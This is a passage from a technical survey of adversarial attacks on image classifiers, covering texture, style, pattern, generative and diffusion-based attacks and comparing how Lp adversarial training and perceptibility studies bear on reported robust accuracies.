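The adversarially trained network has the lower rate at every setting, by a factor of three to five. At the weakest setting, its rate is barely above its 1.38% under BIM's L-infinity noise. Even if the samples contained only about 90 and 70 images, as the cAdv rates suggest they might, chance would produce a gap as wide as the one in the last row only about once in a hundred tests.

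cAdv transferred about equally well to both networks, so different weaknesses alone probably don't explain why tAdv transferred worse to the adversarially trained one. That network seems to be less sensitive to something specific to tAdv, either the texture itself or the fine detail that carries it. As with cAdv, a direct attack could do much more damage.

Xu and colleagues ran tAdv directly on the two CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks from their hue and saturation test, using a random training image as the texture source. The attack succeeded on every image against the standard network and on 78.8% against the PGD-trained one. The PGD-trained network therefore keeps about 17% robust accuracy, or 21% if the success rate includes images the network already misclassified. A nearest-neighbour texture source or more optimisation steps might lower this further.

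PGD training helps against tAdv, although most attacks still succeed. Training on tAdv itself reduced the attack's success rate to 66.2%, so PGD training achieved over 60% of that reduction. Training on tAdv also helps against PGD, reducing the success rate of PGD at 4/255 from 99.6% to 62.5%.

### Changing style statistics

Xu and colleagues designed an attack that works on the internal features of an image. It borrows from style transfer the idea that the mean and standard deviation of each VGG19 channel represent an image's style, while the pattern of high and low activations within the channel represents its content.

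Before attacking anything, they train a decoder, a network that turns VGG19 features back into an image. They take pairs of training images from the same class, give the features of one image the means and standard deviations of the other, and train the decoder to produce a picture with the content of the first and the style of the second. During the attack, the decoder stays fixed and an optimiser rescales the features B of the victim image:

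$$B'_{h,w,c} = e^{\tau^\sigma_c}\big(B_{h,w,c} - \mu_c\big) + e^{\tau^\mu_c}\mu_c, \qquad |\tau^\sigma_c|,\, |\tau^\mu_c| \le \epsilon$$

Here μ_c is the mean of channel c, and h and w give the position. In untargeted attacks ε is ln 1.5, so the attacker can multiply each mean and each standard deviation by anything from 2/3 to 1.5. For example, if a channel has activations 1, 2 and 3, multiplying its mean by 2/3 and its standard deviation by 1.5 gives about −0.17, 1.33 and 2.83. These values are in the same order but are lower on average and more spread out. An optimiser is used to find the factors that most mislead the classifier, with a second loss that penalises content the decoder fails to preserve.

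Xu and colleagues measured these accuracies on three adversarially trained models. "Decoder only" means the image went through the encoder and decoder with no change of style. The ImageNet model is one of Xie's networks, with added layers that filter noise out of the features.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Decoder only | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Madry | 77.84% | 41.43% | 77.35% | 7.05% |
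| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.97% | 54.02% | 84.01% | 8.64% |
| ImageNet, denoising | 51.25% | 12.50% | 54.00% | 1.25% |

The two CIFAR-10 models keep about a tenth of their clean accuracy. In the separate experiment with the ResNet-18 networks, the attack succeeded on 100% of images against the standard network and 94.0% against the PGD-trained one, so Lp training gave very little protection.

The decoder-only column shows that large pixel changes do not defeat these models by themselves; the attack works because an optimiser chooses the change. On CIFAR-10, passing an image through the decoder moves it by an L2 distance of 1.85, well over the usual limit of 0.5, but lowers the Madry model's accuracy by only half a point. The style attack raises the distance to 4.08 and lowers accuracy by 70 points. The contrast is sharper on ImageNet, where the decoder alone produces an L2 distance of about 45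 and the attack raises it only to 55.

These figures reflect changes in colour as well as texture. Xu and colleagues found that the means mostly control the background and overall colour tone, and that an encoder with more layers changes outlines and textures as well as colours. Their CIFAR-10 encoder stops early, at the second block of VGG19, so the 7.05% and 8.64% may be due in large part to colour. The ImageNet encoder reaches the fourth block.

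People do not easily notice the changes. In three-second comparisons using images made to attack a standard ResNet-50, viewers picked the attacked image as the realistic one 41.9% of the time on average.

### Patterns laid over the image

Other attacks add a pattern to the image and optimise its details. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the ImageNet-UA benchmark, which includes Gabor noise, small striped patches scattered over the picture. The attacker adjusts properties of the stripes such as their orientation.

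They score a model M under attack A by adding up its accuracies at six strengths and dividing by what training on that attack can achieve:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 and scored their accuracy against each attack relative to ATA, the best accuracy at each strength among networks trained on that attack. They averaged the scores over six attacks: Gabor, simulated fog and snow, elastic warping, L1 noise and changes to JPEG coefficients. The standard network averaged 14.0. L2 training raised the average to 50.7 at a limit of 9.4 (on the 0-to-1 pixel scale), while L-infinity training reached at most 42.3, at 4/255. Raising the L-infinity limit to 32/255 lowered the average to 31.8, although it raised the score against L-infinity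 attacks from 72.1 to 88.1.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) kept the title *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* for a 2023 revision, which has more attacks and uses the full ImageNet dataset. Every attack in it is a differentiable function of the image and a set of hidden variables, and PGD searches over those variables within a fixed limit. Besides Gabor and Snow, several produce visible patterns:

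- **Wood** overlays concentric rings, like the grain of a plank, and bends them.
- **Glitch** greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar.
- **Kaleidoscope** adds coloured polygons and optimises their colours and the brightness of their edges.
- **Pixel** makes parts of the image blocky and optimises how blocky each part is.

At medium strength, which the team checked with a human study, these were the robust accuracies:

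| Model | Clean | Gabor | Wood | Glitch | Kaleidoscope | Pixel | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.9% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 1.2% | 23.9% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50, L2 5 | 56.1% | 2.5% | 19.4% | 12.2% | 0.3% | 9.7% | 15.4% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.1% | 12.8% | 47.9% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 9.7% | 30.2% |
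| ViT-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8% | 19.5% | 47.2% | 13.8% | 8.1% | 11.9% | 27.1% |
| Swin-base, standard | 85.3% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 16.2% | 6.0% | 6.9% | 4.3% |

Lp training makes ResNet-50 much more robust to Wood, Glitch and Snow but barely helps against Gabor and Kaleidoscope. The L-infinity model retains 44% of its clean accuracy under Wood and 2% under Gabor. The newer architectures do better under most patterns, but not all of the improvement comes from adversarial training. Swin-base, a transformer trained only on clean images, has the highest accuracy in the table under Gabor and Glitch, but 0% under L-infinity attacks.

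Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because the L2 ResNet-50 averages 13.9% over their eight main attacks, compared with 10.0% for the L-infinity one. This advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack, where the L2 model scores 39.7% and the L-infinity model 6.9%. Without that attack, the L2 model averages 10.2% and the L-infinity model 10.4%. These results therefore give little reason to prefer either norm for the visible patterns.

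On CIFAR-10 the same kinds of attack do much less damage. Dai and colleagues ran them at medium strength on their two WideResNet-28-10 models:

| Training | Clean | Gabor | Wood | Glitch | Kaleidoscope | Pixel | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | 85.5% | 68.9% | 64.2% | 75.9% | 39.4% | 20.6% | 36.8% |
| L2 0.5 | 91.1% | 66.9% | 70.9% | 80.3% | 30.1% | 15.0% | 24.6% |

Gabor noise reduces an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 to 1.2% accuracy on ImageNet, while the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model keeps 68.9%. These results are hard to compare because ten classes are easier to distinguish than a thousand, and "medium" noise may not be equally damaging on both datasets. The comparison also lacks a standard CIFAR-10 model, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 68.9% comes from Lp training.

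All these attacks overlay something on the image or degrade it, so they test a classifier's resistance to clutter as much as its reliance on texture. None of them replaces an object's own surface with another, as tAdv is meant to do.

### Evidence that Lp-trained networks rely less on texture

Standard ImageNet networks depend heavily on local texture. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) asked whether adversarial training changes this. They trained ResNet-18 networks on Caltech-256 (photographs of 257 object categories) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They altered the test images to damage either texture or shape, without using an optimiser, and applied the same kinds of change for every network.

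The stylised images are photographs repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces most of the texture but keeps the overall shapes. The shuffled images are photographs cut into a grid with the pieces rearranged, which keeps local texture but breaks up the shapes.

They call their other test "saturation", but it has little to do with the strength of colours. It pushes pixel values towards the ends of the scale. A value v between 0 and 1 becomes

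$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At p = 2 nothing changes. At p = 8 a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at p = 1,024 it becomes 0.998, while a value of 0.4 drops to 0.002. A light grey pixel therefore turns white, whereas multiplying saturation in HSV would leave it grey. The image loses its fine shading but keeps its strong edges.

The table gives the share of originally correct images that each network still classified correctly. The underfitted network is a control that was trained only on clean images, but its clean accuracy is closer to that of the adversarially trained networks.

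| Training | Stylised, Caltech | Stylised, Tiny | p = 1,024, Caltech | p = 1,024, Tiny | 4 × 4 shuffle, Caltech | 4 × 4 shuffle, Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.8% | 7.3% | 20.0% | 1.9% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Underfitted | 9.8% | 7.2% | 23.1% | 2.7% | 33.4% | 23.6% |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 19.8% | 18.8% | 51.9% | 34.0% | 20.1% | 16.1% |
| L2 12 | 20.1% | 19.3% | 50.8% | 35.9% | 21.0% | 17.0% |

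The Lp-trained networks do better than standard networks when images lose their texture and worse when images lose their shape. The underfitted control shows that lower clean accuracy does not explain the advantage on images without texture. Lower clean accuracy may explain part of the disadvantage on images without shape, since underfitting alone lowers the score on shuffled Caltech images from 51.5% to 33.4%.

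The stylised results are weaker than the extreme-pixel ones. On Caltech-256, the L-infinity network scores only three percentage points higher than the standard one, and it misclassifies the stylised versions of four-fifths of the images it had classified correctly. Training with larger Lp perturbations doesn't help on stylised images. A network trained at 1/255 scores 22.1% on the same images, compared with 19.8% at 8/255. On the extreme-pixel images, the network trained at 8/255 does better, scoring 51.9% compared with 34.8% at 1/255.

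Lp training gives no general advantage when pixel values move towards mid-grey. On CIFAR-10 at p = 0.5, the standard network keeps 56.0% of its correct answers and the L-infinity network keeps 47.0%. Hsiung and colleagues also found Lp-trained CIFAR-10 models weaker under contrast changes.

### Whether less reliance on texture stops an optimised attack

Bhattad and colleagues' transfer test and Zhang and Zhu's stylised images are both consistent with the idea that a network that relies less on texture will resist texture attacks. But neither experiment included a search for the texture that would most mislead the adversarially trained network. A network can give texture less weight on average and still respond strongly to a few particular textures, and an optimiser needs to find only one of them.

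Kang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that had no adversarial training but was trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of repainted photographs meant to make networks depend less on texture. Its UAR score against Gabor noise was 8.1, compared with 4.9 for an ordinary ResNet-50. These scores correspond to average accuracies of about 5% and 3%. Its score against the JPEG attack stayed at 1.8, and its average over all six attacks rose only from 13.2 to 14.6. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image operations and does not specifically target texture, raised the Gabor score to 11.1 and the average to 23.2.

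Gabor noise covers an object's texture instead of replacing it, so this evidence is indirect. The closest direct evidence is the tAdv attack on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, where Lp training clearly helped but the attack still succeeded on 78.8% of images. CIFAR-10 images are too small to show much texture, and Zhang and Zhu left them out of their stylised test because of their low resolution. Running tAdv on Zhang and Zhu's Caltech-256 networks would show whether the networks that best classify stylised photographs are also the most robust to textures chosen to fool them.

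## Editing attributes with generative models

Attribute attacks change what a picture shows, for instance by adding glasses to a face or making it look older. They use a generative model, a neural network that has learned to produce realistic images whose content the user can partly control. Few experiments have tested Lp-trained models against these attacks, and most of those used faces or digits. In one, an L-infinity-trained face classifier kept 10% accuracy, but that figure probably comes from about 30 photographs. On ImageNet classes, Lp training made a network more resistant to changes in fine detail but less resistant to changes in large features such as shape.

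### Following the gradient through a generator

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (*Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, 2019) edited faces with two kinds of generator, Fader Networks and AttGAN. In both, an encoder compresses a photograph into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into a picture. The decoder also takes a short attribute vector a, with one entry for each property, such as glasses or age.

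As a Fader Network trains, a second network learns to predict the attributes from the encoded photograph and the encoder learns to remove them, so the decoder has to rely on the attribute vector. AttGAN does not require the encoder to remove the attributes, and uses a classifier to check that the edited picture has the requested ones. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), so its generator trains against another network that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

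The attacker minimises the same margin loss L as ReColorAdv, which reaches zero once another class scores as high as the original one. The search changes only a:

1. Encode the photograph and start from an initial attribute vector.
2. Decode to get an edited image, and run the classifier on it.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to a, passing back through the classifier and then the generator.
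4. Update a with the Adam optimiser and keep each entry within its allowed range.
5. Stop when the label changes or the iterations run out.

Step 3 uses the chain rule. For attribute k and the values x̃ᵢ of the edited image,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}\,\frac{\partial \tilde{x}_i}{\partial a_k}$$

Suppose raising the glasses entry by one unit darkens a pixel beside the eye by 0.4 and leaves a background pixel unchanged. If the loss has a gradient of 2 at the eye pixel and 5 at the background pixel, its gradient with respect to the glasses entry is 2 × (−0.4) + 5 × 0 = −0.8, so adding glasses lowers the loss. The classifier is more sensitive to the background pixel, but the glasses entry cannot change that pixel. A 256 by 256 colour image of a face has 196,608 values, while this attacker controls one to six numbers.

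### Results on ordinary face classifiers

Joshi and colleagues mainly attacked a small convolutional network that classifies gender in CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They report the network's clean accuracy as 99.7% in the paper's main text and 95.6% in the appendix. They attacked 500 test images and compared their search with the most damaging of ten random edits.

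| Generator | Attributes | Accuracy, gradient search | Accuracy, worst of ten random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader | glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader | age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader | nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader | glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader | age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Fader | glasses, age, smiling | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| Three Faders in a row | glasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
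| Three Faders in a row | age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| AttGAN | glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | the same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

A single Fader Network with three attributes does much more damage than one with a single attribute. Joshi and colleagues prove a related result for a far simpler case. Two classes form clouds of points centred on θ* and −θ*, with spread σ, and a linear classifier separates them with a unit vector w. The attacker can move a point only along k fixed directions, the columns of a matrix U, and by at most ε in any coordinate. The share of points that the attacker can push into the wrong class is then at most

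$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(\langle w, \theta^*\rangle - k\,\epsilon\,\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\|w^{\top}U\|_\infty\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

as long as the difference in the inner brackets is not negative. Other things being equal, a larger k shrinks that difference and weakens the guarantee. The theorem limits what an attacker with few attributes can do to a linear classifier. It doesn't show that more attributes must help, or that the same limit holds for a deep network.

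In the AttGAN rows with five attributes, ten random edits lowered accuracy more than the gradient search did, so the 70.4% reflects a poor search and is weak evidence of the classifier's robustness. Accuracy on random edits may also be low because AttGAN may render some faces badly, and because adding a moustache to a woman's face can change the gender a person would assign. The Fader attack carries a similar risk because it lets attribute values run from −3 to 3, while the CelebA labels only record whether an attribute is present.

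Joshi and colleagues did not ask people to label the edited faces, and *SCOOTER* lists their paper among those with no evaluation of image quality. They also did not attack an adversarially trained model. Their best attack changed some pixel values by up to 87% of the full range, far beyond the usual 8/255 limit.

### Mixing feature maps: SemanticAdv

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, attacked face verification, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The attacker wants a photograph of one person to match a chosen other person. The attack uses StarGAN, a generator that can add or remove attributes such as blond hair, and works on its feature maps, the grids of activations between encoder and decoder. With c for the original attributes and c_new for the edited ones, it mixes two maps:

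$$f^* = \beta \odot G_{\text{enc}}(x, c) + (1-\beta) \odot G_{\text{enc}}(x, c_{\text{new}}), \qquad x^* = G_{\text{dec}}(f^*)$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and β has a separate value between 0 and 1 for every position and channel. If an entry is 2 in the original map and 6 in the blond version, β = 0.75 gives 3. An optimiser adjusts β until the system's description of the face is close enough to its description of the target person. A smoothness penalty discourages large differences in β between neighbouring positions.

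Qiu and colleagues also tried a simpler version in which a single number moves the whole attribute vector from c to c_new. On their ResNet-101, this succeeded 0.08% of the time, compared with 100% for mixing feature maps at the same threshold. The edited faces matched the target at most 0.31% of the time before any optimisation of β. Adding blond hair or glasses alone therefore almost never matches the target here, and the attack depends on the much greater freedom that β provides. Joshi and colleagues achieved more with a few numbers, but they only needed to flip a binary label, not imitate a particular person.

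To test adversarial training, Qiu and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 networks to tell apart ten people from CelebA, one with standard training and the other with Madry training at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Under SemanticAdv, the standard network's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 0%, and the L-infinity-trained network's fell from 86.7% to 10%. The L-infinity-trained network kept 46.7% accuracy under PGD.

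All these accuracies are multiples of 1/30, so the test set probably contained about 30 photographs. In that case the L-infinity-trained network got three right and the standard one got none, a difference that chance could easily produce. Three out of 30 is 10%, the same score expected from guessing among ten people, and is compatible with a true accuracy from about 2% to 27%.

In a separate study, 77 people saw an original and an attacked face for two seconds and chose the one that looked more reasonable. They chose the attacked face 39% of the time when the attack had to meet the strictest matching threshold and 45% of the time at a looser one. The study did not test whether the attacked face still looked like the original person. An attacked face can look natural and still have drifted towards the target person, in which case the system's answer would be partly right.

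### Generating new images instead of editing old ones

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) generated new images instead of editing existing ones. Their generator, an AC-GAN, takes a list of random numbers z and a class y and produces an image of that class, such as a handwritten 7. When a photograph is edited, researchers can check that the classifier got the original right. The generated images have no original for comparison, so *SCOOTER* excludes them from its definition of unrestricted adversarial examples.

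The attack searches over z for an image of class y that the classifier assigns to a target class t. It minimises

$$-\log f\big(t \mid g(z,y)\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\big) - \lambda_2 \log c\big(y \mid g(z,y)\big)$$

where g is the generator, f gives the classifier's confidence in a class and m is the length of z. The first term raises the confidence in t. The second keeps z close to its random starting point z⁰, so that the search doesn't return the same picture every time. The third uses an extra classifier c, part of the AC-GAN, to keep the picture in class y. For the Madry network, Song and colleagues set λ₂ to zero, so nothing in the loss checked that the digit was still the right one. A second version of the attack also adds a little noise to each pixel.

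The researchers attacked the published Madry network for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They also attacked their own PGD-trained networks for classifying SVHN house numbers and gender in CelebA.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD success rate | Generated images judged valid | Same, with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Madry | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
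| SVHN, PGD-trained | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, PGD-trained | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Song and colleagues call the last two columns success rates, but these differ from the other success rates in the literature. The search restarts from new random numbers until the classifier gives the target label, so every image counted has fooled the classifier. The percentage is the share of these images that people assigned to the intended class. It doesn't measure how many attempts the search needed, and subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a robust accuracy.

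The human check is important for generated images because a search for disagreements between predicted and intended labels finds the generator's mistakes as well as the classifier's. Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit 1% of the time and a classifier mislabels 1% of the correctly drawn digits. The labels would then disagree for about 20 of every 1,000 images, and the classifier would be right about half of those. Song and colleagues had five online workers label each image and kept only the images whose majority label matched the intended one. On real MNIST digits, the majority label matched the true label 99.6% of the time. They left out CIFAR-10 because its classes are more ambiguous for online workers.

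A network with the same architecture as the Madry model but no adversarial training classified 95.1% of the valid images correctly, and a PGD-trained ResNet classified 93.7% correctly. The search evidently found weaknesses particular to the Madry model rather than digits that are difficult in general. Song and colleagues did not run the same search on a standard network, so their results don't show whether Lp training made the attack harder.

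### Changes inside an ImageNet generator

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, came closer to the usual benchmarks by attacking ImageNet classifiers. They generated images with BigGAN, a generator for ImageNet classes, then edited them by changing the activations inside the generator. Although they started from synthetic images, they still compared each one with an edited version of it.

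If layer i normally computes gᵢ from the activations aᵢ₋₁ before it, the attacked generator computes

$$a_i = g_i(a_{i-1}) + p_i \odot \sigma_i$$

where pᵢ is the attacker's change and σᵢ is the normal spread of each activation. Changes to early layers alter coarse features, such as the shape of a building, and changes to late layers alter fine ones, such as the texture of a brick. The search limits the combined L2 size of all the pᵢ and relaxes the limit slightly after each step, until the classifier outputs a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives the average size needed, so higher numbers mean more robustness. Sizes are comparable only within a column.

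| Classifier | All layers | First 6 | Middle 6 | Last 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 4/255 | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet-B4, no adversarial training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

The attacker needs changes 14 to 19 times as large to fool the Lp-trained networks through the last six layers, but only about a third as large through the first six. Dunn and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is counterproductive against coarse changes. They suggest that Lp-trained networks learn to ignore fine detail and so depend more on large features, which may be just as unreliable. This fits Zhang and Zhu's finding that Lp-trained networks do worse when an image loses its shape.

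The conclusion depends on confining the attacker to early layers. When all layers are available, the attacker needs changes more than eight times as large to fool the Lp-trained ResNet-50s as to fool the standard one. EfficientNet is equally robust without adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is 85.2%, compared with 57.9% and 55.5% for the Lp-trained networks. A stronger standard model can therefore match the Lp-trained networks against this attack, except on fine detail.

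The paper gives the L2 training limit as 0.3, which may be a typo for 3.0, since such a small limit is unlikely to have lowered the network's clean accuracy by 18 points. On MNIST, an L2-trained network was more robust than a standard one to fine changes and about equally robust to coarse ones.

Five judges voted on each image, and in a typical test they rejected about 53 of 192 BigGAN images before any attack because the images did not show the intended class. The judges voted again after the attack, and an attack that changed the true class counted as a failure. The attack on all layers still succeeded on more than 80% of the remaining images for every classifier. These attacks were targeted and used a gradually expanding limit, so they do not give a robust accuracy comparable with the colour and texture results.

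### Diffusion models and hidden pixel noise

Many newer attacks use diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise in small steps. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes how DiffAttack, a method by Chen and others, edits an existing photograph:

1. Run the denoising process backwards to find a latent, a set of numbers from which the model can rebuild the photograph.
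2. Rebuild the picture and run the classifier on it.
3. Pass the gradient of the classifier's loss back through the denoising steps and update the latent.

Extra loss terms balance the attack's strength against preserving the image's structure. The latent has no separate entry for glasses or hair colour, so the attacker has less control over which attribute changes. Participants in the *SCOOTER* study noticed signs of editing in images from all three diffusion attacks it included.

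Faces remain a common target. *DiffAttack* (2026), a different method with the same name, alters a face's latent representation to evade recognition. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses CIFAR-10 with attack images generated by a diffusion model, but it is about purification, which cleans an image before classification.

A generator can also add small pixel changes to a visible edit. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found strong signs of this in DiffPrivate, a diffusion attack on face recognition. Denoising filters raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points under DiffPrivate, but by at most 6 points under BoundStyle, the paper's own attack, which changes only the latent code of a StyleGAN3 face generator.

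Adversarial training on pixel noise showed the same contrast, raising accuracy under DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points but changing accuracy under BoundStyle by only about one point in either direction. This suggests that Lp training protects against the hidden noise but not the visible edit. The evidence is indirect, because Shapira and colleagues trained on faces that BoundStyle had already edited, with noise of up to 24/255 added afterwards. A model trained on noise alone might behave differently.

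Training on BoundStyle itself helped more. On a standard set of face pairs, an undefended ResNet matched 70.8% of same-person pairs under a medium-strength attack and 39.5% under the strongest, while the version trained on BoundStyle matched 84.3% and 50.7%. Under the strongest attack, people also became much worse at telling whether two photographs showed the same person, so some of the model's errors there may be cases where the edit changed the apparent identity.

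## How attack strength is set, and why reported figures are hard to compare

Published accuracies for L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models under colour attack range from 8.4% to 74.9%. The models all score between 84.8% and 87.3% on clean images, so most of the spread probably comes from differences between the tests.

| Robust accuracy | Retained fraction | What the attacker can change | Search | Source |
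|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4% | 10% | hue and saturation of the whole image, almost without limit | up to 1,000 random trials | Hosseini and Poovendran |
| 50.6% | 60% | a colour map, up to 0.06 per CIELUV channel | 300 gradient iterations | Laidlaw and Feizi |
| 54.5% | 63% | a colour map, with the same attack's original limit | 200 gradient iterations | Laidlaw and colleagues |
| 70.8% | 81% | hue of the whole image, by any angle | ten gradient steps | Hsiung and colleagues |
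| 74.9% | 88% | a colour map, up to 0.1 per RGB channel | 300 gradient iterations | Laidlaw and Feizi |

Each figure measures something different. The 8.4% is the share of images still classified correctly when an attacker can give the whole picture almost any tint and has 1,000 tries. The 70.8% is the share still classified correctly after a short search for a hue that causes an error. The 50.6% and the 74.9% come from the same network, and the 24-point difference reflects the choice of colour space and the limits that go with it.

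Only the 50.6% and 54.5% figures are nearly comparable. They come from the same attack, run on different networks for different numbers of iterations. The 3.9-point gap between them is smaller than the 4.8 points that Laidlaw and Feizi's network loses when the attack runs for 300 iterations instead of 100, so the figures give no reason to think that either network resists recolouring better.

### Limits without a common unit

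An L-infinity limit of 8/255 is expressed in brightness levels, ReColorAdv's limit of 0.06 as a fraction of a CIELUV channel's range, and a hue limit as an angle. No fixed factor converts one into another. Rotating the hue by 180 degrees turns pure red (255, 0, 0) into cyan (0, 255, 255), a change of 255 levels in every channel, but leaves a grey pixel unchanged. For any pixel, a hue rotation can change a channel by at most the difference between the pixel's largest and smallest channel values. The same hue limit therefore allows large changes to a photograph of a parrot and almost none to a photograph of a foggy street.

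Researchers could instead match attacks by how easily people notice them. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this with seven kinds of attack at three strengths each.

### How often people notice the change

Online workers saw two ImageNet-100 pictures in turn, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. One was an original and the other an attacked version of it, in random order. The workers then said whether the two were the same or different. Perceptibility is the share of these pairs that they called different. Other pairs showed the same picture twice, and the workers called 4.1% of those different.

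The paper mentions about 1,000 judgements for each strength of each attack, but its total of 14,000 over 21 settings works out at about 670. These are the results for the attacks with limits in pixel values or colours, with the L2 limits converted to the 0-to-1 scale:

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7% (2/255) | 11% (4/255) | 39% (8/255) |
| L2 | 8% (2.4) | 12% (4.7) | 51% (9.4) |
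| ReColorAdv | 14% (0.03) | 42% (0.06) | 75% (0.12) |

With 670 judgements, the margin of error on the 42% is about 4 points either way. It is probably a little wider, because there were only about 2,800 distinct pairs and several people judged each one. The difference between 42% and 11% is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 14% and 11% could be due to chance.

False alarms make the attacks look more alike than they are. Suppose that workers who notice nothing still answer "different" 4.1% of the time. If d is the share of pairs where they really notice a change, the measured perceptibility p is

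$$p = d + 0.041\,(1-d), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{p - 0.041}{0.959}$$

This estimate is about 40% for ReColorAdv at 0.06 and about 7% for L-infinity noise at 4/255. By this estimate, people noticed the recolouring between five and six times as often as the noise, compared with four times as often based on the raw percentages.

Laidlaw and colleagues label the attack limits in each column of their table as similarly perceptible, and they use the medium column to test their ImageNet-100 models. The label doesn't fit ReColorAdv. The L-infinity-trained model scored 55.7% under L-infinity noise and 37.5% under ReColorAdv, but the recolouring was much easier to see than the noise. The fairest match for noise at 4/255 would be ReColorAdv at 0.03, but the paper doesn't report accuracy for an Lp-trained model at that limit.

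On CIFAR-10, the usual limits for noise and recolouring may be closer in how noticeable the changes are. The noise limit is 8/255, which people in the study noticed 39% of the time, close to the 42% for ReColorAdv at 0.06. This could help explain why the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model did better under recolouring than under noise (54.5% against 49.0%), while the ImageNet-100 model did worse under recolouring. But the study used only ImageNet-100 pictures, and people may see changes differently in 32-by-32-pixel images.

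Perceptibility also depends on the model under attack. Laidlaw and colleagues made each set of images against a classifier trained to resist that particular attack. Smaller changes within the same limit may be enough to fool a standard model.

### LPIPS as a substitute for human judges

Human studies are slow, so Laidlaw and colleagues checked whether LPIPS could replace them. For each attack and limit, they compared the average LPIPS distance across the images with perceptibility. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS tracked human judgements better than L2 distance did.

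The correlation of 0.94 describes averages over many images and is much less informative about any single image. *SCOOTER* compares human ratings with 15 metrics that measure how an attacked picture differs from its original. For individual images, even the metric that agreed best with the ratings rarely had a correlation above 0.3, and for cAdv the correlation was close to zero. The human task also differed, since participants rated single pictures without seeing the original. An LPIPS limit may still be a reasonable way to match two attacks on average, but it can't guarantee that a given recolouring is hard to see.

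The scale also depends on the network used to compute the distance. On ImageNet-100, AlexNet gives distances about twice as large as ResNet-50 does, so Laidlaw and colleagues treat a limit of 0.5 with AlexNet as comparable to 0.25 with ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the average distance over their test attacks was 1.13 with AlexNet and 0.88 with a ResNet-50 trained by their own method, a ratio of only 1.3, so no single factor converts one scale into the other.

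LPIPS becomes less reliable when an attacker optimises against it. Two attacks from the same paper, PPGD and LPA, keep the image within an LPIPS limit. PPGD alternates between steps that raise the classifier's loss and projections back inside the limit. LPA adds a penalty once the image passes the limit, and increases the penalty until the image stays inside. With the same limit of 0.5 on AlexNet, people noticed 27% of the LPA images, three times the 9% they noticed for PPGD.

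The network behind LPIPS is also vulnerable to adversarial examples, so an attacker may find an image that LPIPS scores as close to the original although people see a clear difference. R-LPIPS, a later variant, uses an adversarially trained network to make this harder.

### How hard the attack searches

A limit says what an attacker may do, and the search decides how much of that the test finds. Laidlaw and Feizi ran their CIFAR-10 attacks for 100 and for 300 iterations, with these accuracies:

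| Attack | L-infinity-trained, 100 | L-infinity-trained, 300 | TRADES, 100 | TRADES, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
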